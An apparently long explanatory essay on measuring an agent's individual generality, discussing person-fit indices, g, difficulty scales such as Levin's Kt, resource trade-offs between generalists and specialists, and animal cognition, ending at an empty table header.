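Psychologists plotted one person's success against difficulty decades before anyone called the result an agent characteristic curve. In *The Person Response Curve*, Trabin and Weiss (1979) sorted items into levels of difficulty and used a person's proportion correct at each level to check whether the person's answers fitted an item response model. In *The Person Response Function as a Tool in Person-Fit Research*, Sijtsma and Meijer (2001) used such curves to diagnose odd patterns of answers, because most methods reduce each pattern to a single number.

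Many of those numbers are based on an ideal scale that Guttman described in the 1940s, on which anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. Addition and multiplication come close, since hardly anyone can multiply without being able to add. If a person's results fit the scale perfectly, their curve of success against difficulty is a step, so their generality is infinite.

Person-fit indices measure how far a person's answers depart from an expected pattern. Tendeiro, Meijer and Niessen's *PerFit* describes two kinds, which compare the person's answers either with a statistical model or with the answers of a group. Several of the group-based indices listed in Tendeiro's *Package 'PerFit'* are based on Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the person fails the easier item and passes the harder one.

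Suppose a person takes ten items, ordered from easy to hard, and passes numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Passing item 5 but failing the easier item 4 counts as one error. Passing item 8 but failing items 4, 6 and 7 counts as three more. The total is 4, out of a possible 25 (5 passes × 5 failures). The norm conformity index, which dates from the 1980s, is 1 − 2 × 4/25 = 0.68. If we treat each item as a block of difficulty one unit wide, the person's capability is 5, M is 16.5 and squared spread is 33 − 25 = 8, twice the number of errors. The version of normalised generality without the square root is 1 − 8/25, also 0.68.

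With evenly spaced items, squared spread is always twice the number of Guttman errors, and the two indices are always equal. Hernández-Orallo notes that this correspondence breaks down when items cluster at some difficulties, because the older indices count items and use only their rank order. If items of difficulty 1 and 9 are neighbours in rank, swapping them counts as one error, the same as swapping items of difficulty 1 and 2, whereas spread depends on the actual distance between the difficulties. The new measure therefore mainly adds a difficulty scale with units, which need not come from other people's results.

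Person-fit researchers also have a different purpose. They want to find test scores they shouldn't trust, such as those of a weak student who copied some hard answers from a neighbour, or an able student who misread easy questions in a second language. They treat an uneven pattern as a fault in the measurement, and a perfectly even one too. Most item response models assume that success declines gradually with difficulty, so model-based indices tend to flag a sudden drop from success to failure as fitting too well.

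The psychologist James Lumsden treated the unevenness as a trait. He proposed that a person's ability fluctuates during the test, by an amount that differs between people. If the fluctuation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the person's reliability is 1/σ, which is also Γ for the resulting curve. *Person Fit and Person Reliability* describes this change as moving the slope parameter from the item to the person. Ferrando (2014), in *A General Approach for Assessing Person Fit and Person Reliability*, explains that an unreliable person is a misfit in ordinary models, where ability is constant, but that unreliability is one of the person's characteristics if ability can vary.

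Lumsden proposed that items are perfectly reliable and all error lies in the respondents. According to Ferrando and Navarro-González's *Reliability and External Validity of Personality Test Scores* (2021), the predictions of that view are hard to reconcile with the evidence. Ferrando's *A Pearson-Type-VII Item Response Model for Assessing Person Fluctuation* (2025) presents a later, less extreme version, a model for yes-or-no personality questions in which each person has a curve with its own position and slope.

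### Random error or a missing subject?

The random fluctuation in a person's ability that Lumsden described can produce the same curve of success against difficulty as a gap in their knowledge. An agent that succeeds on half the items at every difficulty may have an even chance on each attempt, or it may always solve the same half and always fail the rest. In both cases, its capability is 5 and its spread is 5 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. One attempt at each item isn't enough to tell the two cases apart without further information about the items.

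Hernández-Orallo's 2018 threshold distinguishes the coin-tosser from the agent that reliably solves half the items. It counts an item only if the agent's expected success on it reaches a set level, such as 70%. The coin-tosser's expected success is 50% on every item, so no items count and its capability drops to 0. The other agent keeps its capability of 5 and its spread of 5.

The same happens with a declining curve. Suppose an agent's chance of success is the same for all items of a given difficulty, and falls in a straight line from 1 at difficulty 0 to 0 at difficulty 10. With the 70% threshold, it counts as succeeding on every item up to difficulty 3 and none beyond. Its capability falls from 5 to 3 and its spread from 2.89 to 0. If the decline instead comes from firm limits that differ between subjects, the threshold changes nothing. Thresholding therefore removes random error from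 spread, but requires choosing a threshold. Hernández-Orallo concedes that moving the threshold changes how difficult a task is, which amounts to setting a different task.

It also requires an estimate of the agent's success rate on each item. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable estimate. An agent with a true rate of 50% would get seven or more right 17% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 80% would get fewer than seven right 12% of the time. Researchers can rerun a program hundreds of times, but a person remembers the item. If the only aim is to tell luck from consistent failure across a whole test, two independent attempts per item help a lot. The coin-tosser gets about 25% of items right both times, and the consistent agent gets 50%.

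In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead averaged responses at each difficulty, so random error adds to their spreads. Even without error, a tester has to group the items by subject to find a missing subject, and the measure was meant to avoid that kind of grouping.

### What g can say about one person

Factor analysis sorts abilities into a hierarchy below g, while one person's curve of success against difficulty contains no such hierarchy. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, also call g a dominant predictor of differences between people in education, work, health and mortality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report no comparable test of whether a person's generality predicts anything beyond test performance.

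Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a factor that orders people this well need not describe something inside each of them. They accept that differences in g may cause differences in test scores across a population, but they reject the inference that Einstein's g caused Einstein's answers. They read "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" as a comparison between Einstein and somebody else rather than a claim about Einstein's mind.

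In one example, Einstein continues the number series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. The explanation of how he does this involves perception, working memory and long-term memory, but not general intelligence. Differences in height, by contrast, work the same way within one person and between people, since platform shoes let Einstein reach a higher shelf just as a taller person could. Nobody had shown that this was also true of intelligence.

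Peter Molenaar and colleagues ran simulations in which they gave each individual a different structure, with one factor for some, two for others, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between individuals extremely well. A good fit in the population therefore doesn't establish that the model holds for most of its members.

Weinberger replied that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least some of its members, so if g causes differences in scores, changing John's intelligence must change his scores. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) answers that a g score of 1 means only that 84% of the population score lower. John's g score would fall from 1 to 0 without any change in John if everyone else's average rose by one standard deviation, just as Vincenzo Nibali would have lost the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France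 if another rider had gone faster.

This defends the logic, but Borsboom finds the resulting picture of g neither desirable nor plausible. A search for "genes for intelligence" hardly makes sense if g describes only differences between people. Godman and Bellander, in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, similarly say that such variables do well by the standards of classification and prediction but conflict with the widespread view that psychological kinds belong to persons.

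Schmiedek and colleagues tested part of this directly. They had 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties perform nine tasks of speed, working memory and memory for events on about 100 days over six months. They compared how the tasks correlated across people with how they correlated across days within each person, using an index of how strongly and evenly the tasks shared one dimension. The index has a maximum of 3. Differences between people scored 2.93, while day-to-day variation within a person averaged 2.08. The within-person average fell to 1.06 when the researchers removed slow trends such as improvement with practice.

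The individuals also differed from one another. The researchers used the correlations between people to predict someone's good and bad days on one task from the other eight. After detrending, the predictions for almost all tasks were no better than that person's own average. Similar mismatches occur outside ability testing. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes data in which fear and avoidance always correlated positively across people but correlated negatively over time in a small share of individuals.

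A defender of g can answer that g was supposed to be a stable trait, and a stable trait wouldn't make all of a person's scores rise together on a particular day. Borsboom and colleagues agree, and they also grant that differences between people must arise from processes within them. The daily data therefore refute only the use of g to describe how one person's performance varies over time. The data don't settle whether some lasting feature of a person's brain helps with every kind of problem.

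Individual generality avoids one of these objections, because John's Γ doesn't depend on anyone else when the difficulties are taken from the items. But Γ only summarises results across tasks and doesn't identify a process. Neither Γ nor g is part of the steps by which Einstein arrived at 13, and two people with the same Γ may have used entirely different methods.

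## The difficulty scale and the set of tasks

Γ describes a single agent only if the task difficulties used to calculate it don't come from other agents' results. Its value also depends on the unit of difficulty, where the scale starts and stops, and which tasks the tester includes.

### Where difficulties come from

The most direct way to measure difficulty is by a feature of the task, such as the size of a maze, the number of parts in a planning problem or the noise added to a picture. A tester can measure these before any agent has taken the test, so the difficulty score doesn't depend on a population of agents. But someone has to guess which feature makes the task hard. A huge maze, for example, may be easy because its exit is beside the entrance. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes such measures as ad hoc and usually tied to one domain. There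 is no obvious way, for instance, to put the width of a maze and the number of digits in a multiplication on one scale.

Difficulty can also mean the resources that a solution needs, such as memory, computing time, energy or training data. These scores don't depend on a population either, provided the tester works them out from the task and not from who succeeds at it. In a borderline example from Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report, the difficulty of a classification problem is the number of decision trees that one standard program uses for it, so the scale depends on a particular kind of program but not on a population.

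If difficulty is measured by human success rates, an item that 90% of people pass is easier than one that 30% pass. A program's score then depends on the human population sampled, but doesn't change when other programs appear. Many tasks that people find very hard are easy for machines, and vice versa, so a program's successes may look scattered on a human scale even if they stop at a clear limit on a scale suited to the program.

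The last source of difficulty estimates is the results of other agents like the one being tested, but the choice of agents can reverse which items count as hard. Suppose three programs pass only items 1 to 5 of a ten-item test, and a fourth passes only items 6 to 10. If an item's difficulty is the share of programs that fail it, items 1 to 5 are the easy ones, and only the fourth program fails easy items and passes hard ones. If ten copies of the fourth program are added, eleven of the fourteen programs fail items 1 to 5, so those become the hard items. The original three programs now fail the easy items and pass the hard ones, even though their answers are the same. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn about this problem, since anyone can copy a program. A tester can estimate difficulties from one group and keep them fixed when scoring newcomers. The newcomers then don't affect the scale,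 but their scores still depend on the group used to set it.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, doubts that difficulties derived from a population suit AI. They work for people, who are numerous and change slowly. Frontier AI systems are few and constantly replaced, so the difficulties may change too often to be useful. Burden would rather compare each system with a fixed standard, but admits that this requires a much better understanding of the ability being measured.

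There is some evidence that such a scale can remain valid for models that weren't used to build it. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and estimated the difficulty of every question with a simple item response model. They sorted the questions into ten bins by difficulty and tested the Qwen3 models, whose results had not been used in the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest. The order held up better than Burden's objection would suggest, though bin averages can hide changes in the order of individual questions, and one new family of models is only a mild test.

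The same study provides evidence against using human ideas of difficulty for language models. On most of the benchmarks, the estimated difficulties had little or no positive correlation with school grade, expert ratings, question length and similar measures. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another. None of these measures is a human success rate, so the results are stronger evidence against using experts' judgements and surface features than against using scales based on how many people pass.

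A poor scale can also make an agent look less general than it is. Burden suggests that people may find it easier to name the capitals of countries near their own. If so, a Belgian and a Peruvian who each know all the capitals out to some distance from home can't both show a clean step from success to failure on the same scale. At least one will seem to miss easy questions and get hard ones right. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept a version of this when they treat a group's average γ as a sign of how well the difficulty scale explains its behaviour. A low γ may mean that the agent is uneven, or that the tester has put the tasks in the wrong order for it.

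### Levin's Kt

The most ambitious attempt at a scale for all kinds of tasks comes from the theory of computation. Levin's Kt, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, counts both how long a solution is and how long it takes to run:

Kt = the smallest value of L + log₂ S among all programs that solve the task,

where L is a program's length in bits and S is the number of steps it takes. The logarithm is there because of what it costs to find the solution by brute force. There are about 2^L programs of length L, and running each for S steps takes 2^L × S steps in all. The logarithm of that total is L + log₂ S, so each extra unit of difficulty doubles the search.

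The C-test, a set of letter-series problems, uses this scale. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* gives "a, d, g, j" as a series of difficulty 9, with the answer m. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has difficulty 12. It interleaves two simpler series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and one running forwards in steps of two (a, c, e), so the answer is g. On this scale, it takes eight times as much searching as the first series.

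The calculation is easy to follow in a tiny invented language. Language A has four instructions: print the current letter, go forward one letter, go back one letter, and repeat from the top. Each takes 2 bits, and every program starts at the letter a. Language B is the same except that its forward instruction moves three letters. The table gives the best program for printing five letters of each of two series.

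| Series | In language A | In language B |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 3 instructions, 13 steps: Kt = 6 + 3.7 = 9.7 | 5 instructions, 21 steps: Kt = 10 + 4.4 = 14.4 |
| a, d, g, j, m | 5 instructions, 21 steps: Kt = 10 + 4.4 = 14.4 | 3 instructions, 13 steps: Kt = 6 + 3.7 = 9.7 |

The alphabet is the easier series in language A but the harder one in language B, because a program in B has to go forward three letters and back two to advance by one.

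A missing instruction matters less in a full programming language than in these two, because a programmer can define it, such as one for going forward three letters, and reuse it. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently, generalizes this. For any two languages that can express every program, the length of the shortest program for a task differs by at most a constant c, which depends on the languages and not on the task. Translation also takes running time, but if it slows every program by at most a fixed factor, it adds only another constant to Kt.

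The guarantee is weak because the constant c can be larger than the whole range of a test. Published C-test results, for example, run only from difficulty 7 to 14. Tasks can also move by different amounts. A uniform move would shift every curve along the scale and leave its spread unchanged, but one task may become harder by c while another becomes easier by c. In the table, the two series move 4.7 units in opposite directions. A perfect step at difficulty 20 could therefore take almost any shape between 20 − c and 20 + c. Its spread could rise from zero to as much as 1.4c, and its generality could drop from infinity to as low as 0.7/c.

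In his 2018 report, Hernández-Orallo defends the scale by comparing it with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence, which weights each task by 2 to the power of minus its complexity. In their definition, the constant that depends on the choice of reference machine is in the exponent, so a change of 10 bits can multiply a task's weight by 1,024. On a difficulty scale, the same change shifts a task by up to 10 units, which matters less as agents become more capable. This is an advantage, but Hernández-Orallo concedes that two reference machines might lead to very different scales and so to different scores.

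Kt is harder to apply outside letter series. In a series, the solver has to find the same rule that generates the letters, but a complicated environment can have a very simple solution, so the tester must apply Kt to the solution. The tester also has to specify how good a solution must be. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, adds that a single question has no difficulty on its own. The shortest program that answers "30 + 0" just prints 30, and any other sum can be answered by printing its result in the same way. We can sensibly call 30 + 0 easy only as one case of addition, where the program must handle all the other sums too.

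The length part of the formula can also be misleading. A long, arbitrary string that then repeats has a long description, but anyone who can look back at it can continue it. A random string has the longest description and no rule to discover. Burden objects that difficulty scales of this type are often hard or impossible to compute. The length of the shortest program is uncomputable in general. Kt can be computed because it limits running time, but at difficulty 40 the search takes about a trillion steps.

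### The unit changes the answer

Suppose two rats run square mazes of different sizes. Each rat has its own size limit for each type of layout. The weaker rat's limits are evenly spread between mazes 1 and 5 metres wide, and the stronger rat's between 8 and 12 metres. Spread is the standard deviation of these limits, which is 4/√12, or about 1.15 metres, for both rats. The table shows the same results under different measures of maze size.

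| Unit of difficulty | Weaker rat's spread | Stronger rat's spread |
|---|---|---|
| Width in metres | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Log₂ of the width | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Area in square metres | 7.0 | 23.1 |

When difficulty is measured by width, the two rats are equally general. On the logarithmic scale, the stronger rat is almost four times as general as the weaker one, but by area it is less than a third as general. All three scales rank the mazes in the same order, and the rats' performance in each maze is the same.

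Normalising doesn't solve this. If the largest maze is 16 metres wide, the version of γ without the square root is 0.966 for the weaker rat and 0.978 for the stronger one when difficulty is width. When difficulty is area, the order reverses, with 0.981 for the weaker rat and 0.966 for the stronger one.

Some conclusions still hold when the difficulty scale changes. A step remains a step however the scale stretches, so perfect generality doesn't depend on the unit. Changing from metres to feet multiplies every spread by the same number, so comparisons between agents stay the same. Two agents that fail in the same narrow part of the scale are also fairly safe to compare, because a smooth rescaling stretches both curves by about the same factor. Comparisons are less reliable when one agent is much more capable than the other, and any claim that generality rises or falls with capability depends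 on such comparisons.

Those claims need a reason to think that going from 2 to 3 on the scale is as large an increase in difficulty as going from 10 to 11. Hernández-Orallo prefers scales whose units can be added, and Kt has such a unit, a doubling of the search. An agent with a spread of 2 around difficulty 8 and another with a spread of 2 around difficulty 20 both have limits that typically vary by a factor of four in search effort. Counted in raw search steps, the second agent's limits would be thousands of times further apart. The formula for generality can't settle whether doublings are the right thing to count, so that choice needs a separate argument.

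Difficulties from the simplest item response model, the kind Kordi and colleagues used, have a more awkward unit. The model assumes that every agent's success falls off at the same rate, and it spaces the items to fit that assumption as closely as possible. This spacing then partly determines the result when a tester uses the scale to compare how fast different agents' success falls off.

### From trivial to impossible

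The curve also has to be complete. If a test stops before the difficulty at which an agent fails every item, part of the drop is missing and the agent looks more general than it is. Take two agents whose success rates decline in a straight line, one from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at 10, the other from 100% at 5 to 0% at 15. Both have a spread of 2.89 and a generality of 0.35. On a test that ends at difficulty 10, the less capable agent's scores stay the same, but the more capable agent's spread falls to 1.61 and its generality rises to 0.62. Comparing the two would make generality appear to rise with capability, though the difference comes only from where the test ends. An agent that passes every item gets a spread of zero and counts as perfectly general.

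Missing easy tasks similarly distort the results, because the tester has to assume how the agent would have done on them. Suppose the test of the less capable agent starts at difficulty 4. If the tester assumes perfect success on everything easier, spread drops from 2.89 to 1.99 and generality rises from 0.35 to 0.50. If the tester assumes failure instead, spread rises to 4.28 and generality drops to 0.23. For the letter series, whose human results begin at difficulty 7, Hernández-Orallo assumed perfect success below that. This seems safe for adults facing simple patterns, but it would be much less safe for programs, which can fail at tasks that look trivial.

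A test that covers the full range of difficulty Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend doesn't need these assumptions, but AI benchmarks rarely cover that range. In 2018, Hernández-Orallo said that nobody puts Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in a translation benchmark, because the book is so hard to translate that it wouldn't distinguish between systems. As systems improve, designers replace the easy tasks with harder ones, so successive benchmarks cover different ranges of difficulty.

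### General at what?

On a test of multiplication, with difficulty measured in digits, a pocket calculator's curve is a perfect step and its generality is infinite. This is correct as a measure of generality within multiplication, where the calculator has no gaps.

Suppose a common difficulty scale runs from 0 to 10, with the calculator's limit at 8. Suppose also that we add other kinds of task that the calculator can't do at all, and that these make up the same share of the tasks at every difficulty.

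| Share of tasks that are multiplication | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality Γ | γ without the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Half | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| One in ten | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| One in a hundred | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.26 | 0.20 |

The calculator's generality drops sharply as soon as the test becomes broader, as it should. But Γ then rises again as multiplication becomes rarer, because an agent that fails nearly everything has a curve close to a step at zero. Γ alone therefore doesn't distinguish a broad agent from one that fails consistently. Capability does, and γ, which allows for the lack of room near the end of the scale, keeps falling.

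Hernández-Orallo accepts that generality is always relative to a set of tasks. A program can be general within an intelligence test and still be a specialist by any wider standard. Burden mentions computer models from around 1990 that beat most people at Raven's matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning with patterns. A program could solve these perfectly and be unable to do anything else. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, show how restricting the tasks can change what a test measures. They propose testing agents in environments that respond to their actions with observations and rewards. If the actions affect only the rewards and not what the agent sees next, the test measures prediction but not planning.

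One option is to include all possible tasks, but they can't all count equally. If every possible outcome is equally likely, the "no free lunch" theorems imply that all methods do equally well on average, so differences in capability and generality vanish. Hernández-Orallo proposes giving each level of difficulty the same weight, then choosing evenly among the possible solutions at that level, and only then generating tasks that those solutions solve. Choosing solutions first guards against a test full of tasks that look different but can all be solved with the same trick. The choice still depends on the language used to write the solutions.

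He says that in practice one can measure generality on any battery that has a difficulty scale. That is reasonable if the claim is as narrow as the battery, for example "general at multiplication" or "general at letter series". Even then, the harder items must test the same thing as the easy ones. A number series based on the Fibonacci numbers is hard for people who have never seen them, but it mostly tests whether someone already knows them.

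Generality also depends on the mix of subjects in the test. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want it to be independent of how many items a test has at each difficulty and in each subject. Averaging the results at each difficulty achieves this for difficulty but not for subjects. The agent with no ability in one of four subjects had a generality of 0.35. If the missing subject supplied only a twentieth of the items at every level, and the agent still solved everything else up to difficulty 6.67, its generality would be 0.69. The tester can calculate generality without dividing the items into subjects, but whoever wrote the test has already set each subject's weight by choosing how many items to include from it.

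## Why limited resources may favour covering easy tasks first

An agent with limited memory, energy or time has to leave some tasks unsolved. It can specialise, but Hernández-Orallo argues in his 2018 report that it can also save resources by leaving out the hardest tasks in every subject. He is answering the problem that opens the report, which is that limited resources seem to force agents to specialise and so rule out general intelligence in any real animal or machine. If harder tasks take more effort and all difficulties are equally likely, leaving out the hardest tasks is the way to reach a given capability with the least effort.

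### What a unit of capability costs

Suppose that solving tasks of difficulty h costs h units of effort. The total effort behind a curve is then M, the area weighted by difficulty. Rearranging the formula for spread gives

M = (Ψ² + S²) / 2.

For a given capability Ψ, effort is lowest when spread S is zero, which means solving everything up to Ψ and nothing beyond.

The 2018 report describes an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and can improve in two ways. It can learn all the tasks from difficulty 10 to 11, or it can push further in a tenth of the tasks. The last row of the table adds what the narrow improvement would need to match the broad one.

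| Improvement | Extra effort | Extra capability |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks from 10 to 11 | 10.5 | 1 |
| A tenth of the tasks from 10 to 17.6 | 10.5 | 0.76 |
| A tenth of the tasks from 10 to 20 | 15 | 1 |

The effort in each row is the extra capability multiplied by the average difficulty of the new tasks (0.76 × 13.8 in the second row).

The size of the advantage depends on how fast the required effort rises with difficulty. If each extra unit of difficulty doubles the effort, as it does in a brute-force search, the effort that raises capability by one unit when spread across all tasks raises it by only 0.35 units when concentrated on a tenth of them. If all tasks take the same effort, neither approach has an advantage.

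The example also counts the resources for each task separately, though tasks can share them. A calculator that can multiply ten-digit numbers needs little more than extra memory to multiply longer ones, so handling harder tasks in the same subject can take few extra resources. A method that works in many subjects instead lets a system cover more subjects with few extra resources.

Hernández-Orallo calculates the resources needed to cover many tasks when their solutions have nothing in common. If difficulty is the length of the shortest solution in bits, there are about 2^h solutions at difficulty h. Storing all of them up to a capability of Ψ takes (Ψ − 1) × 2^(Ψ+1) + 2 bits, which is 18,434 bits for a capability of 10 and almost 40 million for a capability of 20. An agent that searches for solutions when it needs them uses less memory but more time. With difficulty measured by Levin's Kt,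 he puts the expected search at 2^(Ψ/2) steps, or about 1,000 for a capability of 20. That is actually the search time for a task of middling difficulty. The average is about 76,000 steps, because the hardest tasks take so much longer.

### Selection among random individuals

Hernández-Orallo also simulated a population under pressure to save effort. He generated 200 individuals with random results on 200 items. Those who solved at least half the items survived selection for capability, and those who needed less than twice the minimum possible effort survived selection for low effort. A second simulation started with individuals whose success declined with difficulty, and allowed only 25% more than the minimum effort. The table gives the correlation between capability and generality Γ among the survivors.

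| Selection | Random results | Declining success |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| For capability | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| For low effort | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| For both | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The effort formula is enough to explain these results. The plotted survivors fit a single effort limit for everyone, which keeps Ψ² + S² below a fixed number. The more capable an individual is, the lower its spread must be for it to survive. For a very large population with random results and a limit at the average individual's effort, a normal approximation gives correlations of 0, 0, 0.42 and 0.56. These are close to the simulated values, especially given that only about one individual in twelve survives both kinds of selection.

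The simulations therefore add little to the algebra. They show that a limit on effort links capability and generality, but the existence of that limit and the way effort adds up are assumptions. They also have only one round of selection and no inheritance, so they don't show a population evolving towards generality. In the random population, even the individuals that survive both tests have spreads of roughly 87 to 100 items, compared with 100 for a constant curve at 50%.

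### Which tasks count, and how much

Treating all difficulties as equally likely is a strong assumption about which tasks an agent will meet. A different weighting can remove the advantage of generality or even make all agents equal.

The no-free-lunch theorems describe the extreme case in which every possible outcome is equally likely. Suppose a learner sees 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and has to predict the next digit. If all six-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally common, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, so a learner that continues the pattern is right half the time, and so is one that always bets against it. The theorems extend this to all methods of learning. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies a distribution of tasks.

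Hernández-Orallo accepts the theorems but rejects their assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. Animals and computers learn successfully, which they couldn't do if that were true. Physical laws and the behaviour of other agents also make some patterns much more common than others.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses a similar argument by Goldblum and colleagues, who attribute broad generalisation to the simple structure that real data and learning models share. It questions what this simplicity is relative to, and objects that past success can't by itself justify relying on the same method in future. It defends universal prediction on the more modest ground that no realistic alternative would do much better, even though the method isn't guaranteed to predict accurately.

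Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight:

universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates environment μ, and V(μ) is the agent's expected reward there. A few very simple environments can therefore dominate the total. The weight also depends on how simple the environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing it well is difficult.

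Hernández-Orallo defines what he calls policy-general intelligence by weighting all levels of difficulty equally, and then all solutions within each level. If difficulty runs from 0 to q, an agent's expected success on a random task is its capability Ψ divided by q, so maximising average success also maximises capability.

This weighting strongly favours easy tasks. If difficulty is the length of the solution in bits, there are 8 solutions at level 3 and 1,024 at level 10. Because the two levels have equal weight, each solution at level 3 counts 128 times as much as one at level 10. Storing all the level 3 solutions takes 24 bits and storing all the level 10 solutions takes 10,240, but both levels add the same amount of capability. If every solution of up to 20 bits had the same weight instead, about half the total weight would be at level 20, so an agent that solved everything up to level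 19 would fail about half the tasks. Easy tasks would still take fewer resources to learn, but only in proportion to the length of their solutions.

### When specialising wins

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also start from limited resources but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that an agent that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a good objection to attempting every task, but not to solving every task up to a fixed difficulty. An agent with such a limit uses no energy on harder tasks, and if difficulty is solution length, only finitely many solutions fall within the limit.

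Their better argument is that natural environments and markets reward success on a small subset of tasks. Hernández-Orallo agrees that specialising is worthwhile when hard problems of one kind are more common than many easy problems. In his example, a small increase in the value of the favoured tasks reverses the result. If success in the favoured tenth of the tasks is worth k times as much as success elsewhere, the broad improvement scores 0.9 + 0.1k and the narrow one 0.76k, so the narrow one is better once k is above about 1.36.

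The best plan is to take on tasks in order of reward per unit of effort, starting with the highest. Suppose effort equals difficulty and one of ten equally common subjects gives three times the reward of the others. The agent should then solve tasks up to three times as difficult in that subject. With 50 units of effort, a perfectly general agent solves everything up to difficulty 10 and earns 12 units of reward. The best specialist reaches difficulty 22.4 in the favoured subject and 7.5 in the rest, and earns 13.4, but its generality is only 0.22. If effort instead doubles with each unit of difficulty, triple the reward justifies going only 1.6 units further. Unequal rewards can therefore produce anything from a narrow specialist to a slightly uneven generalist, depending on how steeply effort rises with difficulty.

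The calculation also assumes that each success earns its reward separately, but Goldfeder and colleagues point out that organisations below a certain standard disappear. If customers pay only for the best chess program, a program that is fairly good at chess and twenty other games earns nothing.

They then argue that human beings are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whom even fairly simple programs can beat. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that they confuse general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They answer that real brains have only finite memory, time and attention. That is a fair reply, but losing to a computer at chess shows limited capability, not low generality. To show that people are specialists in Hernández-Orallo's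 sense, one would need to measure difficulty on a common scale and find that people fail at chess tasks that are easier than tasks they can solve in other areas.

Some of the same arithmetic applies to a suggestion Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make in passing, that limiting an AI system's resources could make it safer while keeping it general. An effort budget of 50 keeps capability at or below 10, but it limits the hardest task the system can solve to difficulty 10 only if the system is general. A system that spent the whole budget on a tenth of the tasks could solve those up to difficulty 31.6.

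### General and specialised minds in animals

Biologists face the same question about animals. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) ask why evolution would produce domain-general cognition, which works across many kinds of problem, when specialised skills seem to need fewer resources. Natural selection can give a food-storing bird an excellent memory for places without making it more intelligent in other ways. Such a skill needs little brain tissue and helps the bird directly. Domain-general cognition seems to need a lot of brain tissue, which uses energy and slows an animal's development. The animal must also still learn the skills that keep it alive.

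Burkart and colleagues nevertheless find growing evidence for a general factor in animals. In mice, one factor usually explains 30–40% of the variation in performance on cognitive tests. In a comparison of 62 primate species, one factor explained 65% of the variation in behaviour such as innovation, social learning and tool use, and it correlated with brain size. The evidence is weaker in studies that test individuals of several species together. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports results similar to those in mice for most of the bird species tested, but not for song sparrows.

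Hernández-Orallo attributes domain-general cognition to unpredictability. If most of the tasks a species faces change within a few generations, no one kind of task justifies a large share of its resources, which are best used to cover the easy tasks. A specialised solution is worth developing when the same problem recurs for thousands of generations. Burkart and colleagues describe the same contrast between unpredictable and stable conditions, and some of their evidence fits it. Larger brains are associated with greater success in colonising new places among birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians, and there is some evidence of this in fish. Spotted hyenas may be an example of specialisation, since they match the larger monkeys and apes in social cognition but show no sign of comparable ability in other domains.

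Unpredictability alone doesn't explain why so many species still have small brains. Burkart and colleagues think the explanation is the resources a large brain requires, and that social learning makes those requirements easier to meet. A young animal that can copy its mother turns extra brain tissue into useful skills more reliably than one that has to discover everything for itself. In the resource argument's terms, social learning reduces the effort each solution takes. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* likewise suggests that cognition may not be equally useful everywhere, and that its resource demands and evolutionary history may limit it.

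Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, and so doesn't justify conclusions about how cognition evolved. This is a serious problem for evidence based on correlations. Individual generality doesn't depend on correlations, but it doesn't identify a cognitive mechanism either. An animal with fifty separate skills, each reliable up to the same level of difficulty, would be highly general by this measure. The resource argument can explain why an animal might solve many kinds of easy problem, but not why it would solve them with one general mechanism, which is a large part of what puzzles Burkart and colleagues.

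Testing even the narrower claim requires difficulty scales for animals' tasks and estimates of the resources that solutions require. Hernández-Orallo suggests estimating these resources from the energy that the relevant parts of the brain use, or from the genetic changes that produced a skill. He also proposes comparing the capability and generality of species as different as octopuses, hyenas, koalas and crows with their brain tissue and social lives.

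## Tests whose difficulty is built into the items

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on people, macaques, rats and a range of programs. In five of their analyses, the difficulties come from the items themselves. By their rule of thumb, such an analysis needs only one agent and about five items.

| Test | Difficulty of an item | Agents | Mean γ |
|---|---|---|---|
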